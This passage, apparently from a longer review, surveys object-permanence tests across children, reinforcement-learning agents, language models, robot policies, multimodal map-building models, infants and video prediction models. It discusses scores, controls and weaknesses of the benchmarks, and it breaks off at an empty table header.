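The grid task puts the agent on a large ramp above 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. A reward drops into one of them and disappears from view, and the agent must go down and enter the same hole. In the control version, the holes are too shallow to hide the reward.

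The chick task adapts experiments by Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara. The agent, frozen in place, watches a reward roll from the middle of the arena towards one side, where it ends up behind a wall. In the control version, the reward stays visible. In some versions, the lights go out while the reward is still equally far from both sides, and the reward is out of sight when they come back on. The agent may then see only one wall, or two walls of which only one is tall enough to hide the reward.

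With the blackout, the last-seen rule doesn't favour either side, because the agent last saw the reward on the midline. Burden and colleagues add that in their versions the rule would take the agent into lava. Going behind the largest wall works in many of the chick tasks but not with the three cups, and the grid task has no walls to compare.

An agent that combines the two rules could still do well on all three tasks. It would go to where it last saw the reward and, if that spot is visibly empty, search behind the largest wall. Whether it lacks object permanence is debatable, since it keeps looking for a reward it can no longer see.

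### Children, trained agents and an agent with no memory

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues used these tasks in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) to compare 30 children aged four to seven with several kinds of artificial agent. The children used a hand-held controller to help a farmer collect apples while avoiding lava. They first practised on 11 basic and control tasks, which they could repeat as often as they liked, and then played 38 tests with a hidden reward.

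The trained agents used two learning methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts an agent's policy directly, so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Dreamer-v3 also learns a model of how the environment will develop and uses its predictions to choose actions. The researchers trained one agent of each type on each of five curricula:

1. all the basic tasks;
2. all the basic tasks and 300 control tasks;
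3. all the basic and control tasks;
4. all the basic tasks, 300 control tasks and 300 hidden-reward tests;
5. all the basic and control tasks and 300 hidden-reward tests.

Two kinds of untrained agent served as comparisons. Random agents moved without regard to what they saw. A heuristic agent followed fixed rules: approach a reward when it is in view, turn away from red zones, and go around any wall in front. It had no memory, so it could not track a reward that had gone out of sight.

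Each artificial agent played 4,202 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. "Hidden" tasks require object permanence, and "control" tasks are the matching versions with a visible reward.

| Agent | Basic | Cup, control | Cup, hidden | Grid, control | Grid, hidden | Chick, control | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
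| Heuristic | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Random | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| PPO 2 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO 3 | 37.4 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| PPO 4 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PPO 5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
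| Dreamer 2 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Dreamer 5 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Overall, the children passed 73.63% of the tasks they played and the heuristic agent passed 42.79%. Dreamer 3, the best of the trained agents, passed 20.16%. The children's pass rate rose with age, from 67.91% at four to 85.96% at seven, although only three of the children were seven.

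These totals aren't directly comparable, because the children and the agents played different mixtures of tasks. Most of the children's tasks had a hidden reward, while cup tests with a hidden reward and chick tasks with a visible one made up about 70% of the agents' tasks. Weighting the three hidden-reward scores by the number of tests of each type that the children played gives the children 66% and the heuristic agent 27%, which widens the gap from 31 points to 39.

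Hiding the reward made little difference to the children's scores. They did slightly better on the cup tests with a hidden reward than on the cup control, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their control score comes from a single task. Hiding the reward cut the heuristic agent's pass rate from 42% to 11% on the cups and from 58% to 4% on the grid, as expected of an agent without memory.

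On the chick task, however, that agent still passed 49% of the tests with a hidden reward, even though it has no memory and this task best defeats the last-seen rule. This is probably because the chick task lets an agent wander. The cup task traps an agent that picks the wrong ramp, whereas an agent that keeps going around walls in the chick task may come upon the reward and then approach it. The researchers scored whether an agent collected the reward in time, not where it searched first, so an agent could pass by wandering. Scoring the first turn would fix this. The environment records each agent's path, and the researchers analysed the choices those paths revealed, but they did not report the results in their short paper.

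Most of the ten trained agents' results don't show that the agents lack object permanence, because an agent that can't reliably reach a visible reward will fail a search test whether or not it has object permanence. Only PPO 1 and Dreamer 1 clearly beat the random agents on the basic tasks, which require only reaching visible rewards, avoiding hazards and getting around obstacles. The other eight did no better than random movement or did worse, even though every curriculum included all of the basic tasks. Dreamer's basic score fell from 80% to 9% when the researchers added 300 control tasks to its training. The agents may have forgotten earlier skills as they practised new ones, or the training may have been unstable.

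Matching controls are more informative than the basic tasks alone. Dreamer 1 had good basic skills but passed only 4% of the cup tasks with a visible reward, so its 2% with a hidden reward is almost uninformative. Dreamer 3 did badly on the basic tasks, yet it passed 70% of the grid tasks with shallow holes, where the reward stayed visible, and 6% of those with deep holes, where it was hidden. Evidently it could get to the right hole when it could see the reward. This is the clearest sign in the table that hiding the reward caused the failure, although Dreamer 3 had trained on the shallow-hole tasks, which may have widened the gap. The result doesn't show whether the agent forgot which hole held the reward or treated the reward as gone.

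Practice on the tests didn't help much. Dreamer 4 and PPO 4 trained on 300 of the hidden-reward tests, but passed 7% and 0.1% of the cup tests, respectively. Dreamer 4 got its best hidden-reward score on the chick task, where it passed 25%. That was well above the random agents' 3%, but the agent without memory scored nearly twice as high as Dreamer 4.

The random agents are also a weak baseline. They passed only 7% of the hidden cup tests because they seldom got up a ramp. An agent that climbed well but picked a ramp blindly would pass about 33% without object permanence. A score of 20% would therefore beat "chance" in this study but still be worse than guessing among the cups. The children's 61% is above both figures. For this reason, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues require an agent to beat the heuristic agent as well as the random ones. They conclude that only the children showed robust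 object permanence, and they limit the negative finding to the training settings they used.

### Language models in the arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) ran a related test on language models in the same environment. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro control of the Animal-AI agent. At each turn, the model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script of commands to move, turn or reason in words. It could write at most 30 scripts per task.

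The researchers used 40 tasks from the general Animal-AI Testbed, four from each of its ten levels, and ran each model three times on every task. They compared the models with 59 children aged six to ten who had played the same tasks. The models passed some tasks in the two easiest levels, which involve fetching visible rewards and choosing the better of two. They succeeded only occasionally on the harder levels, and the children did better throughout. The researchers also tried showing the models a worked example on the first three levels, but it made no notable difference.

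Only the eighth level tests object permanence and working memory, so each model's score on that level comes from 12 trials of four tasks. The study did not use O-PIAAGETS or its matching controls. Mecattaf and colleagues also point out that the models had trouble steering and often lined up with a reward but just missed it.

The camera schedule is a bigger problem for a hidden-object test. The models received one picture after each script finished and none while it was running, so a model that turned halfway round could miss a reward off to one side. Similarly, if a reward rolled behind a wall during a script, the model might never have seen it disappear, and so would have had nothing to track.

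These models date from May and June 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the scores show only how models performed then. There appears to be no published rerun with newer models. Liu and Lee (2026) tested more recent models on the cup videos, but those models answered questions about a clip and didn't search for anything. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) introduces a successor to the arena. The agent in the successor must coordinate a four-legged body, and there is a separate object-permanence level, but the paper reports no results for any agent. A rerun with current language models would need to show them the frames in which the reward disappears and include versions of each task in which the reward stays visible.

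## Memory tests for robots and multimodal agents

Robotics researchers have built memory tests in which a robot arm must find an object after losing sight of it. A good score is evidence of tracking only if the robot needed memory to achieve it, and many tasks that seem to require memory can be done without it.

### When a task requires memory

A task requires memory if the same current image can call for different actions depending on what happened earlier. The test with three identical cups meets this condition. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement to every task in its benchmark.

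The tester can also use this requirement to check the task itself. If there are K equally likely hiding places and the robot gets one choice, a policy that receives only the current image will choose correctly 1/K of the time on average, however well it controls the arm. If such a policy scores well above 1/K, either the image contains a clue or the robot is getting more than one try.

Most older manipulation benchmarks do not meet the requirement. Dai and colleagues put RLBench, CALVIN, LIBERO and VLABench in this group because policies that see only the current image already do well on benchmarks of this kind. The scene usually shows the robot's progress. If the instruction is to put two mugs in a drawer and one is still on the table, the image shows what to do next. Making the task longer doesn't help, and RoboCerebra is in the same group even though its episodes average 2,972 steps, about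 six times as many as in RoboMME.

Hiding an object is also not enough to test memory. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks from LIBERO and places an extra object between the main camera and something the robot needs. With only that camera, the success rate of π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, fell from 90% to 41%. But the obstacle is there from the first frame, so the robot has no earlier, clearer view to remember. Adding a second camera angle raised the tested models' scores by 22 to 46 percentage points. LIBERO-Occ therefore tests whether a robot can act on a partial view, and a low score is little evidence about its memory.

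### Cubes under containers

RoboMME has 16 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 100 training demonstrations of each. Four of them, the Permanence suite, involve hidden objects:

- In VideoUnmask, the robot first receives a video in which containers cover several coloured cubes. It must then uncover the cube of a given colour.
- In ButtonUnmask, the containers cover the cubes while the robot is pressing a button, so it has to take in the hiding places while doing something else.
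- VideoUnmaskSwap and ButtonUnmaskSwap are the same, except that containers also change places after covering the cubes.

The last-seen rule solves the first two but fails in the swap versions whenever the right container has moved.

Dai and colleagues built 14 versions of π0.5, each with a different form of memory. In two, a separate vision-language model writes down the next subgoal, such as picking up the green cube, with or without image coordinates. Six store visual features from earlier frames. The other six compress the past into a fixed-size state and update it as frames arrive. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each system succeeded. For each type of memory, it uses the variant with the best average on these four tasks.

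| System | Video | Button | Video, swap | Button, swap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without memory | 20 | 22 | 19 | 7 | 17 |
| Compressed state | 32 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 23 |
| Stored visual features | 34 | 32 | 26 | 16 | 27 |
| Written record with coordinates | 89 | 24 | 31 | 14 | 39 |
| MemER (stored frames and written subgoals) | 81 | 72 | 38 | 21 | 53 |
| Correct coordinates from the simulator | 99 | 95 | 99 | 80 | 93 |
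| People | 90 | 92 | 92 | 90 | 91 |

The row with correct coordinates does the job of transparent cups. When the simulator told the policy where to reach, the arm succeeded 93% of the time, so most of the other systems' failures came from not knowing where to reach. Correct subgoals without coordinates brought the mean down to 22%, since naming the green cube doesn't help a robot that can't see it. (The people chose actions from a list and a planner moved the arm, so their scores include no motor errors.)

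Swapping the containers lowered success rates most for the two best memory systems. MemER averaged 77% without swaps and 30% with them, and success with the written record fell from 89% to 31% on the video tasks. These systems may have remembered where the cube disappeared but not tracked it afterwards. However, Dai and colleagues report only success rates for these tasks, and a robot that lost track of the cube and guessed could produce a similar drop. Data on which container the robot uncovered would help distinguish between these explanations.

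The written record scored 24% on ButtonUnmask, probably because a note about pressing a button does not include where the cubes were. After the start of an episode, the model that writes the subgoals receives only the current image and its own earlier notes.

An average over the whole benchmark can hide differences between types of task. The memory with the best average over all 16 tasks, 45%, averaged 25% on the Permanence tasks. It stores visual features and is good at copying demonstrated movements. Dai and colleagues also tried a similar tracking task on a real robot. The policy without memory succeeded in one of ten trials, and two policies with memory succeeded in three and five. Ten trials are too few to rank the two memories.

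### Shell games in simulation

*MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 simulated tasks, including several shell games. In some of these games, the robot must remember which container hides a ball, and in others the containers move after the ball is hidden. Ten of the 90 tasks keep the relevant information in view and serve as controls.

Cherepanov and colleagues also measure how long the cue is gone before the robot has to act on it. Many policies receive several recent frames at once. If a policy sees the last 16 frames, a cue that vanished ten frames ago is still in its input, so the policy needs no further memory to use it. In 28 of the tasks, the gap is longer than 16 frames, the widest fixed window in the policies they surveyed.

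π0.5, trained without any memory on 14 of the tasks, ran 20 episodes of each. On a shell game with moving containers, it succeeded in 7 of 20 episodes, and picking one of the three containers at random would succeed in 6.7 on average. Across the seven tasks with a fixed set of choices, it succeeded in 33 of 140 episodes, against 35.3 expected from guessing. These seven tasks therefore pass the 1/K check, at least with this policy.

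Memory can raise scores on tasks like these. Cherepanov and colleagues cite a related project in which adding a memory module to another policy raised its mean success rate on five tasks from 42% to 84%. But adding a module also changes the computation that produces the robot's movements, so a higher score does not establish that the robot was using a stored fact. The default scoring rule is also a problem, because it counts an episode as a success if the robot meets the goal at any step, which may let the robot try one container after another.

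### A high score without a correct first choice

*Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) examined both problems. One of its tests was the three-cup shell game from MIKASA-Robo, the predecessor of MIKASA-Robo-VLA. The robot sees the cue for the first few steps, then the cups close and it must touch the right one. The paper's policy stores records of what it has seen. In several experiments, it played each layout twice so that it could consult records from the first attempt during the second.

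With a clear view, the robot succeeded in 86.5% to 90.5% of second attempts. That is far more often than one guess per attempt would succeed, but the simulator counted any touch of the right cup, even after the robot had touched a wrong one. Luo and colleagues found that the gripper had approached the right cup first in only about 45% to 50% of the successful second attempts. The robot may have been trying the cups in turn. Luo and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they made this check after seeing the main results.

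In one experiment, the robot approached the right cup first in 88 of 177 successes with its memory working and in 88 of 178 with its memory blocked. Each condition had 200 episodes, so the robot approached the right cup first at least 44% of the time in both, compared with 33% for a random pick. The policy apparently had some information about the ball's location even with its memory blocked. That information may have come from the arm's position, if the arm had started towards the right cup while the cue was visible.

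Luo and colleagues then looked for a version of the game that the robot could solve only from its stored records. On the second attempt, they blanked the camera during the opening frames, when the cue appears. Success fell from 86.5% to 14%, well below the 33% expected from one blind guess.

That drop doesn't prove that the robot had been remembering the cue, because the blank frames themselves disrupted the policy. In another condition, the researchers kept the cue on display after the blank frames, so the robot could see the answer, and it still succeeded only 42% of the time. They had decided beforehand that a policy scoring below 60% was no longer competent. With the cue blanked, success was 14% when the robot kept its records from the first attempt and 14.5% when the researchers cleared them. Since the policy was barely working in either case, this comparison can't show whether it used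 the records.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues left the cue visible, then blacked out the camera image for 85 of the 90 frames. The robot's success rate at touching the right cup fell from 94% to 73.5%, and to 69.5% when they also blocked its memory. They did not record which cup the robot approached first in the dark, so they can't tell how it still succeeded so often with almost no view and no access to its memory.

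### Changing what the memory contains

A more direct way to find out whether a robot uses a remembered fact is to change the fact. Luo and colleagues ran pairs of episodes from the same starting conditions, one with the original memory and one with an altered memory. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the original succeeds, and c the number in which only the altered version succeeds. Then

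net benefit of the original memory = (b − c) / n

share of outcomes changed = (b + c) / n

Blocking the memory in the dark gave b = 9 and c = 1 with n = 200, so the net benefit was 4.5% − 0.5% = 4 percentage points, and 5% of outcomes changed. If b and c had both been 20, the success rates would have been identical even though 20% of outcomes had changed.

But a changed outcome does not show that the stored fact mattered, because any disturbance might have the same effect. So the researchers used a task where the robot sees a coloured cube, loses sight of it, and must choose the same colour from three or five cubes. Before the second attempt, they replaced the robot's records with records from another episode, in which the colour was either the same or different. They also tried an exact copy and a version with the smallest possible numerical change to the stored values.

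| Change to the stored records | Outcomes changed, out of 388 pairs |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% |
| Smallest possible numerical change | 11.9% |
| Records with the same colour | 13.1% |
| Records with a different colour | 14.2% |

The other rows suggest that the robot mostly wasn't acting on the remembered colour. Changing the colour altered only about one percentage point more outcomes than keeping it (90% confidence interval about −2 to +4 points). A tester who ran only the last condition would find that a false memory changed one outcome in seven, and might conclude that the robot was acting on the colour.

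This setting was poorly suited to testing whether the robot really used its memory. The robot saw the colour again at the start of the second attempt, so it didn't need its records. It also scored close to chance, with 34% for three colours and 23.5% for five. In 17% to 30% of trials, it made at least one decision without consulting an intact replacement record. The result is not evidence that robot memories in general are useless. Testers can reuse the same-fact swap, because the other numbers are easy to misread without it.

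Luo and colleagues also built a test that does require memory, called ChainBench. In one episode, the robot learns which drawer holds an object. After other episodes, it must commit to one of two closed drawers that look the same wherever the object is. The robot chose correctly in 53% of 202 cases without memory, and every time with a full memory system. Task success rose from 39% to 74%. Perfect information would not have raised it further, because the remaining failures were in the arm's movements.

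In a separate run of 401 cases, swapping in a record with a different fact changed every decision, and swapping in a record with the same fact changed none. That is the pattern a tester should look for. But a short script looked up the answer in records that the researchers had selected, so the result shows that the swap test can detect the use of a stored fact, not that a trained robot policy uses one. (Interventions on a network's internal activations follow the same logic, but are harder to carry out than editing a separate memory.)

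### Which cup the robot lifts by mistake

Errors can be more informative than the success rate. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models*, report a shell game from November 2026 with a real two-armed robot, three identical blue cups and a red block. After a cup has covered the block, a person slides two cups into each other's places, and the robot must lift the cup that now covers the block. They ran 20 trials with each of four versions of a policy:

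- The version without any history succeeded 6 times, which is about what guessing would give.
- A version with the first frame and up to seven recent frames succeeded 17 times.
- A version with every sampled frame succeeded 18 times.
- A version with a compact memory of fixed size, the team's own design, also succeeded 18 times.

The three versions with history failed seven times in total, and each time the robot lifted the cup at the block's original position. If a robot that lost track picked one of the two wrong cups at random, the chance of this happening all seven times would be 1 in 128. The failures may not be fully independent, because all versions played the same 20 layouts. Even so, the robot seems to have remembered the hiding place and missed the move in these trials. It can't have used the last-seen rule throughout, because that rule is right in only about a third of trials when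 the swaps are random.

In a simpler game, the person covers the block and doesn't swap any cups. The policies made different mistakes on three variations of this game that were not included in their training.

| Successes out of 20 | No history | Recent frames | All frames | Compact memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 6 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Ten-second wait before acting | 7 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
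| Arm pushed towards a wrong cup | 0 | 12 | 14 | 19 |
| Block hidden, revealed and hidden elsewhere | 4 | 11 | 8 | 20 |

After the wait, the input to the version with recent frames no longer showed the block being covered, and that version lifted a wrong cup in all 12 of its failures. The version with all frames reached for the right cup every time but fumbled the grasp six times. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fumbles to the long pauses while this version processed its growing history. Judged by success rate alone, the fumbles would have looked like memory failures.

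When the person pushed the arm towards a wrong cup, the version without history lifted that cup in all 20 trials. This supports the idea that a robot can use its own posture as a cue. When the two versions that kept past frames chose wrongly, they also always picked the cup beside the arm.

When the person hid the block twice, those two versions made 21 errors, all by lifting the first cup. The mistake resembles the A-not-B error in infants, but a habit of reaching can't explain it because the robot had never reached for the first cup. The training game may explain it, because a cup covered the block only once in that game, so choosing the cup that first covered the block always worked. The version with all frames still failed 12 times, even though its input included the second hiding.

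With the compact memory, the robot chose the right cup in all 80 trials of the original game and its variations. These are good results, but the team that designed the memory ran the trials, using one robot and one table.

### Revising an outdated map

The robots in these games could watch the object move. If an object moves while the agent is elsewhere, the agent has to notice later that its information is out of date. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Theory of Space* (February 2026) with multimodal models, which take in both text and images.

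The model explores three connected simulated rooms containing 12 objects. It can turn, look, and move to an object in view. In one version it receives short descriptions, for example that a chair is nearby to the front left, and in the other it receives images. At each step it also writes a map with the position and facing direction of every object it has seen. The researchers then secretly move or turn four objects. The model keeps its memory of the first visit, explores again, and reports what has changed.

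The stability score covers the first exploration, when nothing moves. It is the percentage of checks in which the map entry for an object seen earlier is at least as accurate as it was one step before. The detection score, F1, combines the share of changed objects that the model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

The inertia score measures whether the map stays stuck in the past. For an object's position it is

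s = cos θ × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

θ is the angle between two arrows that start at the object's true new position, one ending at the model's new map entry and the other at its old entry. d is the distance between the two entries, and σ is the model's typical error for objects that have not moved. Suppose a chair moves four squares east. If the model leaves its entry where it was, both arrows point west and d is 0, so s is 1. If it moves the entry one square east and σ is one square, s is 0.61. If it places the chair one square north of its true position, the arrows are at right angles and s is 0. For facing direction, inertia is the share of turned objects whose entry does not change.

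The table gives results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in late 2025, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, position | 67.6 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Stability, facing | 96.7 | 65.4 | 90.8 | 61.8 |
| Detection of moved objects | 98.4 | 68.0 | 98.8 | 82.5 |
| Detection of turned objects | 97.9 | 14.3 | 98.7 | 23.9 |
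| Inertia, position | 12.5 | 34.7 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| Inertia, facing | 5.5 | 68.9 | 7.9 | 51.1 |

Both models found nearly all the changes with text, so they could revise an outdated map when they received the evidence as text. They did much worse with images, and GPT-5.2 also took an average of 6.2 more steps after seeing the last changed object, compared with 0.55 with text.

The facing scores are weak evidence of a failure to revise. During the first exploration, the models read the facing direction of newly seen objects correctly from images only 34% and 44% of the time, and guessing among four directions would give 25%. A model that can't see which way a chair faces may just repeat its earlier answer. The position scores are more convincing because the models perceived positions fairly well. GPT-5.2's inertia of 34.7 suggests that its old map biased the new one.

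The stability scores also need careful interpretation because they treat a slight drift in a position entry as a decline, even if the model is making a reasonable new estimate from vague information. A written map shows only part of what the model knows, and asking the models to write one before answering questions about the rooms made their answers slightly worse. Still, models with more accurate maps tended to answer more questions correctly, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.65 in the image version.

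*ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, which were tested in simulated buildings. People looked from angles that might prove them wrong and changed their minds when one did. The models settled on an answer early and were highly confident whether or not the evidence was good. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores may not describe current systems.

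In what Theory of Space calls a false-belief test, the only agent in the rooms must correct its own false belief by replacing the chair's old location with the new one. In the cup example, the robot also had to keep the old location as a record of what Ana believed. A model could therefore score perfectly on Theory of Space without being able to represent anyone else's belief, although a summary by the Stanford AI Lab presents the whole benchmark as a spatial counterpart to theory of mind.

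## Surprise tests for hidden objects

In a search test, an infant or a robot can fail because its movements are clumsy. A violation-of-expectation test only requires the subject to watch an impossible event and a matched possible one. A stronger response to the impossible event is evidence that the subject expected something else, unless another difference between the two events explains the response.

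### The drawbridge study

Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman described the best-known test of this kind in *Object permanence in five month old infants*. Infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The experimenters repeated this until the infants habituated, meaning their looking time fell to a preset level. Then they put a box behind the screen and showed two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen kept turning through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event.

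Infants often look longer at something new. After habituation, the full rotation was familiar and the shorter one was new, so a preference for new movements alone would have made them look longer at the possible event. Baillargeon and her co-authors concluded that the infants knew the box was still there and expected the screen to stop against it. A control experiment with the box beside the screen, where it blocked nothing, supported their interpretation.

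This reasoning requires both object permanence and the expectation that one solid thing can't pass through another, which psychologists call solidity. An infant who lacked either would have no reason to look longer at the impossible event.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used a similar procedure with younger infants. Researchers often cite these studies as evidence that infants have object permanence several months before they search under covers.

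### What longer looking measures

Critics reply that infants may have looked longer at the full rotation because it contains more movement, or because habituation had made it familiar and infants sometimes prefer what is familiar. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full rotation with no block, a shorter rotation that stopped at a block, or a full rotation apparently through a block. They then tested every infant on all three, plus a short rotation with no block. They concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked.

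Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson ran a similar experiment with ten-month-olds in 2012. They reproduced the original effect, but infants also looked longer at full rotations in general, and longer whenever the box was present. These two preferences alone could produce the effect. Suppose an infant looks at any event for 10 seconds, plus 5 seconds if there is a full rotation and 5 if there is a box. The infant would look at the impossible event for 20 seconds and the possible one for 15, even though it noticed nothing impossible. Without the box, the same infant would look for 15 and 10 seconds, so the gap would still be 5 seconds. An infant who did notice the violation should show a larger gap with the box than without it.

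Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, directly compared infants' responses to a new toy and to an impossible switch. They habituated 20 six-month-olds to an event in which a hand placed a toy behind a screen and the screen dropped to reveal it. Half the infants then saw the hand place a different toy behind the screen, and the screen dropped to reveal that toy. The other half saw the familiar toy go behind the screen and a different one appear. Looking time rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them. But infants looked round at their parent more often after the impossible switch (1.9 times on average) than after the ordinary change (1.1 times).

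Dunn and Bremner therefore recommend counting looks to the parent. But their experiment doesn't fully separate infants' reaction to a violation from their reaction to novelty. Infants had already seen the new toy in the hand in the ordinary change, whereas in the switch they first saw it when the screen dropped. The result also needs repeating because each group had ten infants.

Pupil size offers another measure, because pupils widen with mental effort as well as in dim light. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, showed infants a toy that either stopped in an open doorway or moved through it and off the screen. The door closed for two seconds, then opened. When the doorway was empty, the final picture was the same whether the toy had stopped there or moved on, but it was surprising only if the toy had stopped. Pupils were larger after the surprising disappearance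 among 19 eighteen-month-olds, but did not differ among 28 ten-month-olds.

The ten-month-olds' result is weaker evidence of a late start than it looks, because the difference between the two ages just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07) when Pätzold and Liszkowski compared them directly. They also suggest that ten-month-olds may track hidden objects only when they have a reason to, such as preparing to reach. That would fit the finding that even younger infants reach for objects in the dark.

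Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009), who defend the method in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, say that longer looking reveals an expectation when the experiment has appropriate controls, not that it is always a sign of surprise. The dispute is therefore largely over which controls are good enough. Defenders can also point to what infants do next. Infants tend to bang a ball that seemed to pass through a wall, and to drop an object that they saw float without support. They stop exploring if they learn that the wall had an archway. A liking for movement would not explain such specific behaviour.

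Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, scanned 49 adults while they watched events designed for infants. Early visual areas did not respond differently to expected and unexpected events. Areas involved in directing attention responded more to unexpected events of all kinds, and an area involved in physical prediction responded more to unexpected physical events. This counts against a purely visual explanation in adults, but infants may process the events differently. The dispute over looking time also affects studies of whether infants understand false beliefs.

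### From looking time to prediction error

Researchers measure a video model's prediction error because they can't time its gaze. Many use V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta. V-JEPA's encoder turns frames into a numerical representation, and its predictor uses the representation of the frames so far to predict the representation of the frames to come. The experimenter then encodes the real next frames and measures how far the prediction was from the result. Because V-JEPA compares representations and not pixels, it can ignore details such as the exact flicker of a leaf.

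Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, define the surprise score for a pair of clips as

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average prediction error over a clip. If the errors are 0.46 and 0.41, S is 0.05. Any score above zero counts as correct, however small, so a model that guesses gets 50% of pairs right.

The model processes only a short window of frames at a time, often 16. If a ball rolls behind a wall before the window begins, the model has no information about the ball. Skipping frames makes the window cover more time, but also makes motion jerky and harder to predict.

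The clips usually come in sets of four. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, give the example of a silver ball rolling down a path:

| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick obstacle in the way | Impossible | Possible |

This design deals with the main objection to the drawbridge study. A model that simply has a higher error whenever a ball changes course will be right about the pair with nothing in the way and wrong about the pair with the obstacle, so its accuracy will be 50%.

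This procedure has no exact equivalent of habituation, because training has already given the model its expectations and its weights do not change during the test. The matched possible clip replaces the baseline that researchers get from infants by habituating them until they are bored. Researchers can also test networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, to find out whether the clips contain simple visual clues.

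Testing a passive predictor instead of an agent removes the link between surprise and action. An infant decides whether to keep watching, and may then pick up the toy and bang it. A video model does nothing with its prediction error, which the experimenter calculates. A high error shows that the frames were hard to predict, but not why. Even if the model had a low error on a hidden-object test, a robot using it might not be able to find the object.

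*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an agent. Its world model predicts the result of an action, and a planner uses it to search for actions that lead to a goal. Prediction error rose significantly in all three environments tested when an object suddenly jumped to a random place, but the rise was smaller and not significant when an object suddenly changed colour. However, the test did not hide the objects, and a jump may alter the image more than a colour change does. The test also did not show that a rise in prediction error affects the planner's choices.

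### From near-perfect scores to near chance

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested whether V-JEPA could pick the physically impossible clip from a pair. It did so for 98% of pairs from IntPhys, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel. Two multimodal language models and a model that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks.

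The averages combine very different results for different principles. Garrido and colleagues also compared five smaller V-JEPA models with 20 untrained networks. On object permanence, the trained models averaged 86% on IntPhys, 71% on GRASP and 72% on InfLevel, compared with 51% to 54% for the untrained ones. On solidity, the trained models had no significant advantage on either GRASP or InfLevel. A model like this could fail the drawbridge test even if it tracked the hidden box perfectly, because the test also depends on solidity.

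Garrido and colleagues argue that these results challenge the idea that knowledge of objects has to be innate, since V-JEPA learned from ordinary video and scored above chance after training on as little as 128 hours of it. But they chose the context window length that maximised accuracy for each model and principle, so these are best-case scores.

*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (November 2026) reports that the impossible clips in IntPhys contain a splice, where the fine visual noise changes abruptly. A model can detect the splice without knowing anything about objects, and the four-clip design doesn't prevent this because the splice is in the impossible clips. The researchers rebuilt all 6,480 pairs so that only the physical event differed. A recent V-JEPA model had scored 95% on the original pairs, but the highest score from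 prediction error on the rebuilt pairs was 70.8%, by a different model. Some of V-JEPA's early success may therefore have come from the splice. Scores on IntPhys can also rise without a matching change in what a model represents about the hidden object.

IntPhys 2 is harder. Its 1,416 clips have realistic lighting and backgrounds, and many use a moving camera, so an object may go out of view when the camera turns away. The clips test permanence, solidity, continuity (objects move along unbroken paths) and immutability (objects keep their shape and other properties). The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Bordes and colleagues report.

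| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
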